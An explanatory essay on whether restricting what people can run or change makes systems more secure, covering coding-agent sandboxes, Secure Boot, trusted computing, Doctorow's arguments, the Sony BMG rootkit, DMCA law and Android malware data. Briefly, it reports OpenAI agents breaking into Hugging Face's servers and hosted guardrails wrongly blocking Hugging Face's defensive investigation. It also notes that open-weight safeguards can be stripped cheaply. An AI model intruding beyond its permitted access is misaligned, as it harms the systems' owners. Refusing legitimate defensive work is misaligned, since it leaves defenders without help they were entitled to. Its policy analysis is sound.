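# Security trade-offs of restricting what AI systems can run or modify

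## What can be restricted, by whom and against whom

A restriction on an AI system is a technical limit on what people can run, copy or change in it. The limit may apply to the model, the tools it calls or the machine it runs on. Developers, employers, hardware makers and governments all set such limits, often citing security as the reason. Since at least the early 2000s, critics have argued that locking a computer against its owner makes it less secure. People now make the same argument about AI models, which are only partly like ordinary programs.

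### One request on a company laptop

Suppose a software company gives an employee a laptop with a coding agent on it, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and the employee asks the agent to find out why a payment test fails and fix it. An agent is a model set up to act in steps by calling tools. The laptop mostly runs the harness, not the model. The harness is Anthropic's term for the program that gives the model access to files, checks permissions and chains the steps together.

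The model itself consists of weights, the numbers set during training that, together with a known architecture, determine what it outputs. There are billions of them, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its weights and behaviour. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) point out in *Open-Access AI* that people generally can't deploy a model without its weights. In the laptop example, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers, so the company is using a hosted model. The company could instead download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can copy and change, and run it on its own hardware.

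Inference means running a model on an input to get an output. Here it happens in the provider's data centre. The harness sends the employee's request there, along with any files the model needs, and receives text back. The provider can restrict use at this point without touching the laptop, by screening requests, closing an account or withdrawing the model. A safeguard is anything that makes a model refuse or fail at a prohibited task, whether the developer trains it into the weights or places it around the model.

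The text a model returns is often a request to use a tool, such as a shell, a browser or a database. One request might be to open the test file, and the next to run the test. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes how the harness carries out each call and returns the result, repeating the cycle until the task is done. Because the harness carries out the calls, someone can restrict what the agent does without altering the model. For example, when OpenAI's own staff use Codex, the agent may view proposed code changes on GitHub without approval, while particular dangerous commands can be blocked or held for a person to approve (OpenAI, 2026).

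An agent's runtime environment is the operating system, network access and credentials it runs with. A sandbox limits the agent to certain files, networks and processes. In the settings OpenAI published, Codex can write only to permitted folders, cannot reach pastebin.com (a site where people post text publicly) and must ask before contacting an unfamiliar domain.

The lowest layer is the chips, both the laptop's processor and the ones in the data centre that do the model's arithmetic. A chip can block software that lacks an approved signature from starting. It can also contain trusted hardware, an area whose memory is designed to be hidden even from the machine's owner or operator, and it can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, described an early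 design of this kind for PCs. The hardware in that design computes and certifies a cryptographic hash of the running software, a sort of fingerprint that identifies the program but does not show whether it is safe.

### Who has a stake in the laptop

The company is the owner of the host, the computer on which the agent runs, and is responsible for its security. The employee is the user. OpenAI or Anthropic is the model developer, while Microsoft and the laptop's manufacturer are platform vendors, who decide what the machine trusts when it leaves the factory. A government may regulate any of these parties, and an attacker may try to impersonate any of them. The provider owns the servers where inference happens, so a limit it sets there is a limit on its own machines, even if the company notices the effect on the laptop.

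Their interests overlap only in part. The company wants to keep its source code and passwords from leaking. The employee wants the test fixed and their personal messages kept private. The model developer wants to prevent theft of its weights and misuse of the model. A platform vendor wants to protect its reputation for security and quite possibly its market position. Schoen warned that attestation would let a dominant company shut out its rivals' software. In *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, Doctorow (2012) imagined a government that admits computers at its border only if they start nothing except operating systems with an interception backdoor, meaning hidden access activated by a secret key. An attacker wants the credentials on the laptop and any remote control that another party has built for itself.

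Restrictions that employers place on employees need more care, because the employer owns the machine being restricted. OpenAI enforces some Codex settings on staff machines so that users cannot override them, and its published configuration logs what they type to the agent. Anthropic's *Managed settings* gives organisations much the same control over Claude Code. The organisation's settings override the developer's own on every machine, with some exceptions where a stricter value still counts.

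Schoen accepted that. He wrote that a corporation that owns computers keeps the power to set policy for the people who use them. Doctorow did not think ownership settled the matter. Employers, he said, routinely install their own keys on staff phones and laptops, and can then read an employee's traffic to a bank, a doctor or a union message board even when the browser shows a lock. He also made the commercial argument that workers know things about their jobs that the IT department does not, and that the personal computer got into offices over that department's objections. He admitted that he had no general way of weighing an owner's rights against a user's. His examples show that a limit can protect a laptop and expose the person using it, so assessing a setting that "users cannot override" requires knowing whether the user is also the owner.

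### Set by the owner, or against the owner

A restriction is set by the owner if the owner can see, change and remove it, and it is against the owner if someone else sets it on the owner's machine and the owner cannot remove it. The company's list of blocked websites is set by the owner, even though it restricts the employee, because the company owns the laptop. If the manufacturer had built the laptop to start only one vendor's operating system, and the company could not change that, the restriction would be against the owner.

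The mechanism can be identical in both cases. Code signing is a cryptographic check that lets a machine run only software approved by the holder of a key, and most PCs apply it at start-up under a standard called Secure Boot. According to the US National Security Agency's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025), the firmware, the built-in software that runs before the operating system, holds a list of trusted start-up programs and a list of banned ones. A program runs only if it is on the trusted list and not on the banned one. Changing either list requires a signature from a "key exchange key". Changing which key exchange keys the machine accepts requires a signature from its single "platform key", so whoever controls the platform key can ultimately decide what the machine starts.

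Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8 gave owners control over Secure Boot on some machines and denied it on others. Makers of x86 computers (ordinary PCs) had to let buyers install their own keys and switch Secure Boot off. Makers of ARM devices, including tablets and phones, had to prevent both. Sullivan (2012), in *Free Software Foundation recommendations for free operating system distributions considering Secure Boot*, called the ARM version "Restricted Boot" and campaigned against it, but accepted that Secure Boot "done right" puts users in control. For example, someone who regards Windows as malware can delete Microsoft's key, add another and use Secure Boot to keep Windows off the machine. Similarly, Doctorow welcomed the security chip fitted to most PCs if the owner chooses which signers to trust and the chip reports what it finds on the disk, but opposed it if the keys are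 fixed at the factory.

Real machines fit the two definitions less neatly. The NSA observes that most owners find Microsoft's decisions about what to trust good enough. Relying on those decisions still counts as the owner's choice as long as the owner can take them back, but doing so may cause problems. In 2012 the developers of Fedora, a version of Linux, planned to start it through a small program signed with a Microsoft-backed key. The format allowed only one signature per program, so if a user removed Microsoft's key, official Fedora would no longer start with Secure Boot on. Owners also have no influence on the earliest phases of start-up, which the firmware vendor controls, according to NSA's *UEFI Defensive Practices Guidance*.

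Attestation can likewise protect a computer's owner or work against them. If a company's laptop attests its software to the company's own security team, the team can spot a program that a virus has altered. But a website can also demand an attestation and use it against the owner by turning away anyone whose browser it doesn't approve. Schoen proposed a fix he called Owner Override, which would let an owner who is physically present at the machine make it issue an attestation that does not match the software running. A virus could not do this, so outsiders would still learn of changes made without the owner's knowledge, but they could no longer punish changes the owner made on purpose.

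Schoen acknowledged that with Owner Override, nobody can control what an adversary does with data sent to the adversary's computer, and game companies cannot use attestation to stop cheats. He thought the proposal was worthwhile despite these drawbacks. *Give TCPA an Owner Override* reports that the companies behind the trusted-computing design resisted the idea. A developer that wanted to put secret weights on a customer's machine would probably resist it too, because the override removes the assurance the developer would need.

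### Four questions about any restriction

Restrictions differ in whether the owner can inspect, override or repair them, and in what fails if their key or provider fails. A single mechanism can do well on one of these points and badly on another, as Secure Boot and the coding agent's settings show.

Restrictions are fairly easy to check in both Secure Boot and Claude Code. The NSA lists commands that show whether Secure Boot is on and which certificates it trusts, and a status command in Claude Code shows the source of the policy in force. But these reports are only as reliable as the software that produces them. BlackLotus, malware that exploited a flaw in the Windows bootloader, left machines reporting that Secure Boot was active and enforcing when it had lost access to its lists partway through start-up.

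An override must work only for the owner. If any program on the laptop could lift the limits, malware would, so Schoen's scheme requires the owner's credentials and physical presence. The company's coding agent follows a similar rule. An administrator can rewrite the policy, but the employee, or an agent acting with the employee's settings, is not supposed to be able to.

Repair covers what the owner can do after a flaw or wrong setting is discovered. For most Secure Boot misconfigurations, the NSA recommends a simple fix, which is to restore the factory certificates from the firmware menu. Flaws in Secure Boot itself can be harder to fix. When defenders tried to ban the vulnerable bootloaders that BlackLotus used, the list of banned programs became too large for the memory that many devices had for it. An owner with full authority to repair such a device could still have to wait for a vendor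 to find another solution.

Keys and providers fail in several ways, and the consequences differ:

- A key can leak. In the PKFail case, manufacturers shipped devices with test certificates that should never have left the factory. Some test keys had become public, and attackers could use them to get around Secure Boot.
- A key can expire. Microsoft's 2011 certificates began to reach their expiry dates in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a PC that lacks the replacements starts and works as before but receives no new protections for the early boot process, so it becomes less safe as new threats appear. Some PCs need a firmware update from their manufacturer first, and the manufacturer may offer one only while the device is within its support period.
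- A provider can be out of reach. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as it stood in June 2026, says that Codex fetches a company's cloud-managed limits on a best-effort basis. If it has no valid stored copy and the fetch fails, it carries on without that layer. A company that also installs a policy file on the laptop should keep the limits in that file.
- A provider can turn against its customer. Doctorow cites a robotic car park in Hoboken, New Jersey, whose software locked up in 2006 with the cars inside until the garage's owners paid a licence bill that they disputed.

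Codex and the expired PC keep working with less protection, while the car park stopped working. Neither design is right everywhere. A company might prefer an hour without a coding agent to an hour with an unrestricted one, while a hospital would likely prefer to keep a scanner running. The owner needs to know whether a system will stop or keep working with less protection.

### Security for the host and security for everyone else

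People who argue over these restrictions often use "security" to mean two different things. Security of the host means that attackers cannot take over the computer or network, steal from it or disable it. Security of third parties means that the host's own user cannot use it to harm other people. The old complaint about locked computers is mainly about the host, while the worry about freely available model weights is mainly about third parties, and both can be correct about the same restriction.

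Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because a user can bypass them. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of dismantling such guardrails at under $200 for a determined bad actor. The people at risk are the targets of whatever someone then does with the altered model's help. A company that runs its own copy to fix payment tests does not become easier to break into when a stranger strips the safeguards from another copy, and it may find the freedom to modify its own copy useful.

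A safeguard meant to protect third parties can also hinder a defender. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, Hugging Face wanted AI help with the investigation. Guardrails on advanced hosted models, including Claude Opus and Claude Fable, misclassified its reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead. The guardrails harmed the host's security, but the incident does not show that they gave third parties no protection.

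In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to make them easier. The companies' point about defenders and Amodei's point about safeguards are compatible.

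"Security" can also refer to a commercial interest. Doctorow noted that when listeners control their own computers, they are secure in the use of their music, but the music industry becomes less secure in its ability to charge for each play. A vendor's revenue may deserve protection, but a lock that protects it doesn't necessarily make the host or anyone else safer.

The two aims sometimes coincide. If the company's network policy stops a coding agent from contacting unfamiliar domains, a hijacked agent will find it harder to send out the source code or to attack someone else's server from the company's laptop.

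## The argument that a computer locked against its owner is less secure

The best-known case against locked computers comes from a keynote by Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, at a hackers' conference in Berlin in December 2011. *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011) begins with copyright, but its argument covers every device with a computer inside. The abstract, which Williamson (2012) reproduced in *Cory Doctorow at 28c3*, contains the strongest version of the claim, which is that anything people do to "secure" one such device undermines the security of all the others. Doctorow reached that conclusion in several steps, some of which are much stronger than others.

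### Every program except one

Doctorow starts from the fact that an ordinary computer can run any program anyone can write for it. Most technologies are more specialised, he argued, and lawmakers' instincts come from those. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars without stopping the cars from being cars. No legislature would fight bank robbery by regulating wheels, because nobody knows how to make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Doctorow thought a computer was more like the wheel, because a program such as a spreadsheet is not a part that someone can remove from the machine. Lawmakers see the computer as more like the car, a bundle of features from which the law could delete one.

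Doctorow therefore said that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except those that break a law or cost somebody money. In *The battle for Ring Zero* (2022), he wrote that a computer incapable of running unauthorised programs would be an appliance, whereas manufacturers sell computers that can run these programs but are designed not to.

Doctorow is right that a processor can't be made to refuse only the bad programs, and there are proofs that no screening program can perfectly predict what other programs will do. But a manufacturer can still block everything that isn't on an approved list, as code signing does, if it accepts that this also blocks good programs nobody has approved yet. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants to keep malware out. The list will still have gaps. A web browser, for example, is an approved program that runs code the approver has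 never seen.

If the machine can run the program, something on the machine has to stop the owner from running it. Doctorow called this spyware, and to explain why, he gave the example of a film company that sends a customer an encrypted film and a player that holds the key. The company then has to stop the customer from saving the decrypted film and from finding the key inside the player. Because one customer who succeeds could help everyone else do the same, it also has to stop customers from sharing the film, the key or the method. It has to do all this on hardware that the customer can take apart at leisure. In a later post on Pluralistic, the site where he now writes, Doctorow points out that a bank keeps its safe in its own vault, "not in the bank-robber's basement workshop".

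So the enforcing program must hide itself and resist the owner's attempts to stop it. In his 2012 talk, Doctorow argued that defending a computer begins with knowing what runs on it, and that anyone who hijacks a feature that hides things from the owner can use the computer without the owner finding out. He worried most about computers that people put in their bodies or get inside. He expected to need a hearing aid one day and wanted to be sure that its designers had not built it to hide anything from him.

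### The Sony BMG discs

His main example was the music CDs that Sony BMG, then the world's second-largest record company, was selling in 2005. They carried digital rights management (DRM), software that enforces limits on copying and use. Halderman and Felten analyzed the software in *Lessons from the Sony CD DRM Episode* (2006). Sony BMG used two DRM systems. First4Internet's XCP was on more than 4.7 million discs, and SunnComm's MediaMax was on over 20 million.

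When a customer put an XCP disc into a PC, Windows' autorun feature started the installer. While the licence agreement was on the screen, the installer checked whether any of nearly 200 programs that could copy CDs were running. If it found one, it gave the customer 30 seconds to close it before ejecting the disc. If the customer accepted the licence, the installer added drivers between Windows and the CD drive. When any program other than XCP's own player tried to read a protected disc, the drivers replaced the music with random noise. The player typically allowed three copies of the album.

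An owner with administrator rights could have found and deleted these drivers, so XCP also installed a rootkit, a type of program intruders use to hide their presence. The rootkit loaded early in start-up and altered four basic functions that programs use to look up files, settings and other running programs. From then on, Windows hid any of these whose name began with `$sys$` from every program except those whose own names began the same way.

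The rootkit hid any file whose name began with `$sys$`, including malware, even from an administrator. Malware normally needs high privileges to hide this way, because only privileged code can alter those Windows functions. On a PC with XCP, malware could hide with only an ordinary user's rights, and at least two Trojan horses in circulation took advantage of this. The altered functions also checked for errors less carefully than Microsoft's originals, so an ordinary program could crash the system by calling one with bad input.

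Mark Russinovich found the rootkit on his own PC while testing a detector he had helped to write, and he published the discovery on 31 October 2005. Sony BMG's first remedy made things worse. The discs contained no uninstaller. To get one, a customer had to fill in a web form, wait days for an email, fill in a second form, install some software, and then wait for another email containing a link. That software was an ActiveX control, a component that web pages could call through Microsoft's browser. One of its functions downloaded code from any web address it was given and ran it, without checking the address or the code.

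The control stayed on the PC after XCP was removed, so any web page the customer visited later could use it to install any software. Customers who gave up halfway were exposed too, because the control arrived with the second form. Halderman and Felten confirmed the vulnerability with a harmless test page. They suspected that the supplier had avoided an ordinary download so that it could change or cancel the uninstaller later.

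XCP fits Doctorow's argument almost perfectly. MediaMax fits it less well, because it had no rootkit and an owner could stop its one driver with a single command. But it copied almost twelve megabytes of files to the PC before showing a licence, and left them there if the customer refused. It also set the permissions on those files so loosely that any user of the PC could replace them with malicious code, which would then probably run with almost complete control of the system. If an owner corrected the permissions, the software reset them the next time a protected disc ran. The first patch could trigger the attack it was meant to prevent. The damage came mainly from software that the owner had not agreed to and could not permanently fix, and less from concealment.

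Halderman and Felten blamed incentives for much of this. A start-up has less to lose from a security scandal than a famous record label, and the more PCs its software is on, the more other labels will pay for it. They concluded that there "can be" an inverse relation between how well DRM works and how well users can defend their computers, which is a milder claim than Doctorow's that DRM "always converges on malware". Two careless suppliers are good evidence for the milder claim but little evidence for Doctorow's.

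The copy protection didn't even work. Covering the outer edge of a disc with felt-tip pen made it work like an ordinary CD, and Sony BMG sent customers instructions for bypassing the protection so they could put the songs on an iPod.

### Locks that do not hide

The weakest step in the argument is from "some locks hide from the owner" to "all locks do". A lock has to hide something if its job is to keep a secret on the owner's own machine, such as the key to a film, but not if it only decides which programs may start. With code signing, the vendor keeps the signing key on its own premises, and the device holds a matching public key that can check signatures but cannot produce them. Anyone may therefore read the public key and the code that uses it without gaining the power to approve a program. An iPhone blocks unapproved apps openly, which gives malware nothing like the `$sys$` prefix to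 hide behind.

Doctorow himself provided a counterexample in the summer of 2012, when he welcomed a security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, in PCs whose owners choose which signers to trust. The chip has a public specification, and its makers submit to certification by an industry body. As he described it, the chip checks the signature on the program that loads the operating system, that program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the other programs. Malware may still get in by exploiting a defect in one of these layers, but the design adds no new facility for hiding things. He complained that although Android let owners run any code they liked, it could not verify before start-up that the code was what they thought it was.

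*A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a post on the security practitioner's blog Unmitigated Risk, describes a more recent example, Private Cloud Compute, the servers on which Apple handles AI requests too demanding for its phones. Each server attests to the program it is running, Apple publishes every production build for inspection, and the customer's device accepts or rejects the server. So a lock can be both strict and public. But Apple is restricting its own servers to win its customers' trust, and a vendor that locks a customer's machine has less reason to publish how the lock works.

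Publishing the code also leaves an older objection unanswered. *"Trusted Computing" Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), by the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson, discussed the same generation of PC designs that Schoen examined and asked whose security the hardware was for. With attestation, a record company could rely on its customers' machines to obey the company's rules. A software company could make documents that only its own program would open, which would make it expensive for customers to switch. Such uses could leave owners worse off even if they understood the system perfectly.

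Doctorow gave a security example of this in 2022. Under pressure from the Chinese government, Apple removed working privacy tools from its Chinese app store, including virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's traffic from the local network. Because iPhones accepted apps only from Apple's store, users had no ordinary way to install the tools from elsewhere, and reading the lock's source code would not have helped them.

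Doctorow also argued that nobody can ever repair a flaw in a secure enclave, Apple's form of trusted hardware, because if the manufacturer could patch it, an adversary could too. This is true of flaws in code permanently fixed in the silicon. For other code, a chip can be built to accept only patches that carry the manufacturer's signature, though the signing key could still leak, as keys did in the PKFail case. Doctorow conceded that after twenty years nobody had built the full design that Microsoft's engineers proposed in 2002, and that companies had rarely used the partial versions against their users.

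### Laws against looking inside

If locks sometimes conceal security holes, owners depend on people who look for those holes. Doctorow's legal premise is that governments that rely on locks end up making it illegal to look. Halderman and Felten remarked in their acknowledgements that research like theirs seems to require a team of lawyers.

The main American law is section 1201 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024), it generally forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban covers the lock on a phone or a tractor as well as on a film. A separate part of the section bans supplying tools for circumvention.

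Doctorow restated his case around this law in *It's not normal*, published on Pluralistic in January 2026. He wrote that a chip that can enforce a lock now costs between 25 cents and eight dollars, so a manufacturer can put one in almost anything. The manufacturer can then push out software updates that the owner cannot legally block. He imagined a toaster that accepts only approved bread, and said that modifying it would be a felony with a five-year sentence.

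That overstates the law, because the criminal penalties apply only to people who break it wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Someone who unlocks her own toaster for her own use risks a lawsuit but not prison. But a business that sells kits for unlocking toasters does risk prosecution, and most owners would need such a kit.

Congress also provided a permanent exception for security testing done with the permission of the computer's owner or operator. It allowed for temporary exemptions too, which the Copyright Office considers every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, recommends one only if the preponderance of the evidence supports it. Good-faith security research has had a broad temporary exemption since the 2015 round, four years after Doctorow's talk. In 2024 the office renewed every exemption for which it had received a renewal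 petition, according to Copyright Alliance's *U.S. Copyright Office Activities in 2024*.

Doctorow still calls the exemption process farcical in *Tools vs uses* (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026). An exemption lets a person break a lock, but the ban on supplying tools remains, so exemptions mostly help people who can write their own. Security researchers often can, which makes the process more useful for finding flaws than for letting ordinary owners repair them.

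In the 2024 round, the office also considered an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, such as studies of bias and harmful output, but refused it (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). The Register, Shira Perlmutter, found that the harms supporters described came from "third-party control of online platforms", not from section 1201 (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*). An exemption therefore "would not ameliorate their concerns" (quoted in Levy, *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*).

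Perlmutter agreed that the trustworthiness of AI systems was important but thought that legislators or another agency might be better placed to address it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the office must consult, disagreed and supported an exemption similar to the one for security research. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the Register's recommendation in full.

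By Perlmutter's reasoning, little of the old legal complaint applies to hosted models. A researcher who tests one works on the provider's computers with the provider's permission. The provider can end the work by closing the account, and a copyright exemption can't restore access. The permanent exception for security testing doesn't help much either, because it requires permission from the computers' owner, which is the provider. An open-weight model usually has no lock to break. Section 1201 would matter more for a model that a manufacturer encrypts and ships inside a device the researcher owns.

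Safe harbour proposals deal more directly with the problem of access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test their systems in good faith or suspend those researchers' accounts. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, so that abusers could not simply call themselves researchers. However, researchers would still depend on a promise from the company whose product they are testing. A statutory right would protect them more reliably, but the next regular round of copyright exemptions, due in 2027, cannot create one against a company that closes an account.

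### Whether each failure leads to a stronger rule

Doctorow compared lawmakers to the old lady in the nursery rhyme who swallows a spider to catch a fly, then a bird to catch the spider. A 1996 copyright treaty led to laws against extracting keys from players and against telling others how to do it, but copying still got easier. By late 2011 Congress was considering the Stop Online Piracy Act, which would have blocked websites and, on Doctorow's account, banned tools that could defeat the blocking. These included DNSSEC, a standard that lets a computer check that the answer to a web-address lookup is genuine. That ban would have weakened the security of computers that had nothing to do with copying.

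Doctorow expected other industries to follow Hollywood, with stronger grievances. The US telecoms regulator had already asked for comment on whether software-controlled radios should contain trusted-computing hardware, since a baby monitor running a different program could interfere with air traffic control. Doctorow admitted that some future programs would frighten him too. In *There's no such thing as "age verification"*, published on Pluralistic in May 2026, he described the same pattern. Websites had begun checking users' ages, young people had turned to VPNs to avoid the checks, and politicians from Utah to the UK were proposing to ban VPNs.

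Failed restrictions have led to stronger ones, but this isn't inevitable. Congress dropped the Stop Online Piracy Act within weeks of the Berlin talk, after large protests. Sony BMG agreed to recall the XCP discs, and by 2009 the big record companies were selling most downloads without copy protection. Section 1201 has gained more exemptions over the years. Whether a stronger restriction follows seems to depend on whom the restriction burdens and how loudly they complain, which are political matters rather than consequences of how computers work.

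### When the owner is not the only one at risk

By the summer of 2012 Doctorow was asking what would happen if his side won and every owner controlled their own machine. He took self-driving cars as a hard case, because an owner who alters a car's software can kill other people. He still opposed a lock that accepts only government-certified software, because determined attackers would break it and because a car that is safe only when all other cars behave well is badly designed. The second reason is sound advice for designing a car, but a careful driver is still safer when other people's brakes work. Doctorow allowed that aircraft and nuclear power stations might be exceptions, since regulators already inspect them so closely that one more rule might not spread to other computers.

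Owner control also doesn't protect people who use machines they don't own. The Lower Merion School District, near Philadelphia, gave its pupils laptops with hidden software that photographed them thousands of times, including at home and while they slept. Doctorow used the case in 2011 to show the danger of computers that hide what they are doing from their users. But the school owned the laptops, so letting owners decide what runs on them would not have protected the pupils.

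In 2012 he proposed to solve this with a small, trustworthy start-up program that can suspend one operating system and load another. A customer in an internet café could put the café's system to sleep, start her own from a memory stick and wipe her files when she left. This would prevent the café from spying on her and prevent her from leaving malware behind.

Some owners would rather not be responsible for securing their computers. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, took them more seriously than Doctorow did. In *The Generative Internet* (2006) and a later book, he called PCs and the internet "generative", meaning that they let large numbers of people, without anyone's permission, produce things that the original designers never thought of. He valued this openness highly, but conceded that it also lets in malware, and that if the damage became bad enough, people would choose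 to buy devices that only the manufacturer could change, for protection. Whether they would be better off depends partly on how much malware the locked devices keep out.

Doctorow acknowledged in 2022 that many people on his own side would accept locks that keep unsophisticated users from installing malicious apps. He rejected such locks, citing Apple's store, which until recently had carried apps for secretly tracking a partner while blocking apps that detect such apps. Zittrain looked for a way to keep people safe while leaving their computers open. One idea he discussed was a PC with a switch between two separate systems, a "green" one for important data and approved software and a "red" one in which the owner could try anything.

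## What locked phones and PCs show

Zittrain expected people to choose locked devices if malware became bad enough. More than a billion people now own one, though many bought it for other reasons. There is some evidence of how much malware the locks keep out.

Malware has to get past several defenses to do much harm on a phone. The store reviews an app before publishing it, using automated scanners and sometimes people, and can withdraw it later. Code signing lets the phone detect whether anyone has altered the app on the way. An iPhone normally also requires a signature that traces back to Apple, so an app that Apple has rejected won't start.

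Android has traditionally let developers sign apps with keys and certificates they make themselves, and most do, so the signature doesn't reveal who wrote the app (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, 2020). It shows only that an update comes from whoever signed the installed version. A criminal can publish a fake WhatsApp under a new key, but the phone won't accept it as an update to the real one.

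If a bad app gets onto a phone anyway, the app sandbox limits the damage, much as a sandbox does for a coding agent. A game can't open a banking app's files, and it needs permission to use the microphone. Verified boot protects the operating system with the same kind of start-up checks that Doctorow described for PCs. These checks detect malware that has altered the system when the phone restarts, so an intruder may have to break in again.

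Sandboxes and verified boot can protect owners no matter who holds the keys. App review is more contentious because a vendor can make it compulsory. Most of the available figures are about app review.

### Counting malware inside and outside the store

Google (2025) reported finding more than 50 times as much malware in apps sideloaded from the internet (installed from outside an official store) as in those on Google Play, its own store. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) gives a figure of over 90 times. Neither announcement explains how Google counted. Comparing the number of malicious apps, the proportion of apps that were malicious, or the number of installs could give very different ratios. Google takes a commission on sales through Play, and it used both figures to justify a rule that extends its control to apps outside Play.

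In 2018, Google found potentially harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Google Play, and eight times as often (roughly 0.6%) on devices that had installed apps from elsewhere. The counts came from Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, which Google also uses to keep harmful apps out of Play. This probably makes Play look safer than it is, because harmful apps that the scanner recognises will mostly have been removed from Play already, and those it misses count as clean. People who install apps from elsewhere may also take more risks in general.

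Google has published other large numbers that don't measure how risky an outside app is. It found that more than 95% of installs from major malware families linked to financial fraud came from browsers, messaging apps and file managers, but most apps from those sources could still be harmless. Google also counted more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Play in 2025. It didn't say how many harmless ones it had scanned, and malware authors can generate many variants of the same program automatically.

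The best data from outside Google are older. Kotzias and colleagues studied 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019, using records from customers of NortonLifeLock, a security company where two of the three authors worked. The records showed which app had installed which other app. The researchers called an app unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it, so the term covers aggressive advertising software as well as malware. They traced the source of 412 million installs:

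| Source of the install | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Unwanted share of its app files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Package installers, mostly files opened by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers ("bloatware") | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

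Most unwanted installs came from Google Play because most installs of any kind did. Counting each app file once, however many people installed it, a file from another store was about five times as likely to be unwanted as one from Play. If we instead divide each source's share of unwanted installs by its share of all installs, an install from another store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted.

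By the same calculation, files that people opened by hand were nearly 20 times as risky as Play. That seems closer to Google's claim, although some people may have wanted the apps that the antivirus engines flagged. Installs by bloatware, which the phone's own maker or carrier has approved, were also nearly 20 times as risky. Many of these installers had system privileges, so neither the owner nor a security tool could remove them normally. One pre-installed app, on phones made by Coolpad, contained a backdoor that could install more unwanted apps by faking system updates.

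The unwanted share also varied widely among other stores, from 0.7% for Amazon's and 0.9% for Vivo's to 10.5% for Bazaar, an Iranian store, and 11.7% for Huawei's. An owner free to use any store would have given up very little safety by choosing Amazon's.

These numbers have weaknesses too. The researchers had antivirus reports for only 13% of the app files and treated the rest as clean. Their sample included only people who had installed a security app, and few of the devices were in China, where other stores matter most. The data also can't show what would happen if people who use only Play started getting apps elsewhere. Still, the data suggest that store review makes a real difference and that its size depends heavily on what Play is compared with.

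The EU might have provided a better test. Its Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on iPhones there since March 2024. But Apple still checks every app for malware, a step it calls notarisation, and decides which stores may operate. If malware stayed rare, that would show that a phone can have several app stores while one company checks all the apps, but not what happens without those checks. Public figures on malware from the new stores are scarce. One of the best-known disputes, in February 2025, was about the content of a pornography app in a store called AltStore PAL.

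### Android developer verification

Google has begun to restrict Android apps according to who made them. Developers must prove their identity to Google, pay a fee, and register their apps and signing keys. Before the phone installs an app, a system service checks whether a verified developer has registered it. The rule took effect on 30 September 2026 for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, 2026). According to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026), it will apply worldwide from January 2027, first to seven distributors and then, over several months, to every source of apps.

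Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying or showing a government ID. Phone owners can still install unregistered apps from a computer using a developer tool called ADB, or on the phone itself by following a deliberately slow procedure.

F-Droid, a catalogue of free and open-source Android apps, argues in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Malware* that verification can't stop anyone from distributing malware in the first place, and that a developer Google has already caught would only have to create or buy another account. Google, however, claims that malware on Play fell when it attached real identities to apps, according to *F-Droid says Google's new sideloading restrictions will kill the project*.

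The 2019 data partly support each side. Kotzias and colleagues found one developer of unwanted apps using at least six Play accounts, so that if Google removed some of its apps, the others could stay. Play now asks for more proof of identity, but criminals can buy or borrow identities. The researchers also found apps signed with Android's default keys, whose private halves are public, on 1.83 million devices. Some of these apps impersonated WhatsApp and Minecraft, and they were harder to trace because thousands of other developers used the same key. A register that ties each key to a named developer should make it much harder to hide behind a shared key. Verification will probably make low-budget, repeated fraud more expensive but do little about well-funded attackers.

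F-Droid also objects to the power the rule gives Google, whose terms let it cut off a developer who distributes "malware" but do not define the word. Google already bans some ad blockers from Play and, F-Droid says, has classified some as malware. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, adds that dissidents often can't register safely under their own names. If a government demands that Google block a privacy tool, owners could lose protection, as Apple's Chinese customers did when the company removed VPNs from its store.

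F-Droid would rather let owners choose which organisations vet their apps. This could keep much of the security benefit while leaving owners in charge, though a scammer could tell a victim which organisation to choose.

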